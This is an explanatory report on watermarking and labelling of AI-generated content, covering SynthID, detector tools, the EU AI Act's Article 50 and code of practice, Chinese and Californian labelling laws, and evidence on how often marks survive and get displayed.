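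OpenAI, Google's largest rival in image generation, began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. By then, Rijo reports, Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos. In October it put the total at more than 180 billion items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These totals show that companies can mark content at this scale, but not what share of AI content is marked, because they exclude content from other generators.

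The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that Google's Gemini assistant can also read C2PA metadata and that OpenAI has its own checking tool. The table lists the main options in late 2026.

| Tool | What it reads | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, video and audio | Anyone who signs in |
| Gemini | SynthID and C2PA metadata | Any user |
| OpenAI's verification tool | SynthID and other signs of origin | Any user |
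| Claude Content Checker | Signed metadata that Anthropic attaches to files | Anyone, free of charge |
| Claude text watermark detection | The watermark in Claude's text | Approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools |

Mozilla's reservation now applies much less to images from the biggest companies, but it still holds for text. Google's public detector does not accept text, and an ordinary reader who suspects that Claude wrote a letter can't check it with Anthropic's detector. Each text watermark also has its own key, so a reader who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to try one company's detector after another. Puccetti suggests a central service that would first look for valid metadata and then send the text to every participating company's detector.

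Mozilla recommended making detectors widely available. Young and colleagues are more cautious, because a public detector can also help people defeat the watermark. They advise companies to add safeguards first, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys. Google limits the number of daily checks on its public detector site and bans automated bulk checking. These restrictions make the detector harder to abuse, but they also prevent social media platforms from using the site to screen uploads.

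### What a clean result leaves open

When SynthID Detector finds no watermark, it reports "Watermark not detected". According to Rijo, Google states in its guidance that this result does not entirely rule out AI. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID or hadn't adopted it when the file was made, or heavy editing may have weakened the watermark. Google has published no error rates for the public site, so users can't calculate how much to trust a negative result.

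A failure to find a watermark should reassure people least when they suspect deception, because someone planning a fraud can choose a generator that adds no mark or run a model on their own computer. Suppose a journalist receives a video of a minister taking a bribe. If the detector finds SynthID in it, the journalist has strong evidence that AI made or altered at least part of the video. If the detector finds nothing, the journalist knows only that it could not find a mark from any of four companies in this copy. Showing that the video is genuine requires evidence of where it came from, such as an intact signed record from a camera with secure hardware, or a witness who was in the room.

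## Laws that rely on marking

A missing mark means little as long as many generators add none, but a law can oblige them to. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wanted such a law, and their main recommendations were these:

- Give priority to machine-readable marks, together with efficient detectors.
- Make disclosure mandatory, because bad actors will ignore a voluntary scheme.
- Place the duty mainly on the company that generates the content, and also on the platform that distributes it.
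- Make secure and unbiased detectors widely available, under a global standard.
- Protect creators' privacy by not tracking every step of their editing.
- Try out rules in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, and let citizens take part.
- Teach users what synthetic content is and how to recognise it.

Mozilla's assessment illustrates its third recommendation with the fake images of Taylor Swift, which were viewed 47 million times on X. A mark added by the generator could have helped X recognise the images on upload, but X would still have had to check for the mark and block the images. The example therefore supports a duty to stop such images more than a duty to disclose that they are AI-generated.

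### Who must do what under Article 50

Mozilla's assessment was based on a draft of the AI Act that put the EU's disclosure rules in Article 52. They are now in Article 50, which divides the obligations between providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and deployers (the people and organizations that use them professionally).

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take cost into account. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt.

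Deployers must disclose a deepfake no later than the first time people see or hear it. For obvious satire, fiction or art, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it, but the newspaper must label a deepfake photograph beside it.

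Someone who makes a deepfake for private amusement is not a deployer and has no duty to label it. A fraudster may have that duty but will ignore it. In both cases, the law depends on the provider's mark.

The duties began on 2 August 2026, with one delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added a paragraph to Article 111 that gives providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Providers of newer systems and deployers got no grace period. Most well-known generators were already on sale in August, so the marking duty is too recent for its effect to have been measured.

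A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do much of the enforcement. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, is the first national enforcement body to be fully set up. It adds that common technical standards for marks are still being prepared.

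### The code of practice

Article 50 doesn't specify which marks are good enough. In June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by six independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), set out what a company can do to meet the law. Signing the code is voluntary, and a signature is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that don't sign must show by other, equally adequate means that they comply.

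The code generally requires images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs to carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark.

Signatories must also provide a free detector for their marks. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or fact-checkers. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable, as Anthropic does with its own.

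By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, add a public signpost to the content to show which detector to use, or build a shared detector.

The code offers deployers free EU icons with the letters "AI", alone or with the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". In tests with users in several member states, designs with a written word were clearer and easier to notice. Deployers may instead use their own equivalent label. A deepfake video needs the icon at the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake needs a spoken notice at the start. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the labels are meant to inform people about the content's origin, not its trustworthiness. This limit is sensible given how people respond to the words "AI-generated" in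 experiments, but it means the icon is not designed to warn people about fraud.

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the code at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers that signed. xAI, Midjourney and TikTok are not on the November list, though the law binds them too if they supply generators in the EU. The total is a poor measure of how much content the code covers, because it includes the National Bank of Romania and lists seven offices of the advertising agency McCann as separate signatories.

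### Which recommendations the EU followed

Disclosure is now mandatory, and the duty to mark begins with the company that generates the content, as Mozilla wanted. The EU requires both machine-readable marks and labels, for different people, rather than giving priority to the marks. The code also adopts part of Mozilla's "slow AI" idea, in which companies would prove that their marks and detectors work before releasing a system. Signatories must test both before launch and regularly afterwards.

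The code includes much of what Mozilla asked for on detectors, but not a global standard. It also addresses most of Mozilla's concern for privacy. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content, but details of the edits are optional. Companies must delete any file submitted to a detector as soon as they have checked it.

The largest gap concerns platforms. Bontcheva and colleagues only "encourage" platforms that sign to preserve metadata, and don't require them to look for marks or show them to users. Mozilla had praised another EU law, the Digital Services Act, as a model for this. Its Article 35 requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures they may take, so a platform could choose a different measure. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says that if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and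 spreads it widely, it is unclear how far the provider or platform is liable.

Three other recommendations had little effect:

- Citizens did not get to try out the rules in a sandbox. Companies may test their marks in the AI Act's sandboxes, but these are optional. The user tests of the icons came closest to Mozilla's idea, and they covered the design of a label, not whether labelling reduces harm.
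- Education is optional for signatories. The European Union also softened the AI Act's separate duty on companies to make their own staff literate in AI.
- Mozilla had asked for meaningful measures of success. The code considers marks and detectors effective when people can access and understand the detector's results, and it sets no numerical target. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test reliability and robustness against benchmarks of their own.

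The EU has gone beyond requiring disclosure for images like those of Taylor Swift. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing mark. The ban fits Mozilla's objection that a label comes too late to help the victim.

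### China and California

China puts more of the burden on platforms. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI providers to add visible or audible labels in many cases and to record the content's origin in metadata. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and label content that has it. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, or the platform finds other traces of it, the platform must label the content as possibly or suspected to be synthetic. Providers may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the output and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

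California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. The law doesn't cover text. An amendment of October 2025 delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large platforms, from 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in a file, and makers of new cameras and phones, from 2028, to let buyers attach such data to what they record. Mozilla recommended a similar duty for platforms, which the EU code left optional.

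### Where a marking rule can fail

Viewers are told about a fake only if the tool marked it, the mark survived and the platform displayed a notice. Suppose people make 100 deceptive fakes. Tools that mark their output produce 70 of them, 56 still have the mark when they reach a platform, and platforms show a notice on 28. The table uses these invented figures to show what would happen if one rate changed and the others stayed the same.

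| Change | Fakes with a notice, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Every tool adds marks | 40 |
| Every mark survives until upload | 35 |
| Platforms show every mark that reaches them | 56 |
| Half of the 70 fakes move to tools without marks | 14 |

In this example, a duty on platforms would achieve more than having every generator comply perfectly, but the EU has concentrated on the generators. The last row is a reason to be cautious about any forecast, because people who want to deceive can switch tools in response to the law.

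Measurements from 2025 suggest that both marking and display were weak before the European duties began. Rijsbosch and colleagues audited 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. If the most popular tools were the ones that added marks, the share of pictures marked was higher. But the number of tools matters more to a fraudster than their popularity, and 31 of the 50 lacked adequate marking.

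In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials, the signed metadata of the C2PA standard, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. The same autumn, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested 516 posts of AI-made content on several platforms, and about 30% received a label. This figure combines failures by generators and platforms, so it can't show which were more to blame. People trying to deceive would probably avoid labels more often, since they have a reason to remove the marks first.

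Evidence about advertisers is weaker. In October 2026, Resemble AI published a count of undisclosed AI adverts, but the company sells detection software, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The count also relies on software to identify AI adverts, so any ordinary advert mistaken for an AI one may be wrongly counted as undisclosed.

### The case against mandatory labels

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, opposed mandatory AI labels in December 2024. It preferred voluntary provenance records for all content, so that a photographer could attach a signed record to a real picture, as a company can to an AI-generated one.

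A signed record of when a camera took a picture could expose a false caption, which an AI label can't do. Recording provenance for all content also makes it less important to decide how much AI editing turns a photograph into synthetic content, and it gives honest people a way to support a genuine video.

The proposal's weak point is that it is voluntary. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most generators did not adequately mark their output at a time when European law did not yet require it. Voluntary records would also be missing from most genuine content for years, since people will keep using older phones and cameras. Some people, such as the activists whose safety worried Mozilla, will have good reasons not to attach a record, and their footage would look suspicious if the public came to expect provenance.

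Lawmakers also don't have to choose between the two. The signed metadata in the EU code can be part of a wider provenance system, and California will require cameras to offer provenance records but will let owners decide whether to use them. The think tank's objection is stronger against compulsory visible labels, which in experiments also made people doubt true claims. A hidden mark has no such effect until a platform or detector reveals it, so a government can require generators to add marks without deciding when people should see a label.
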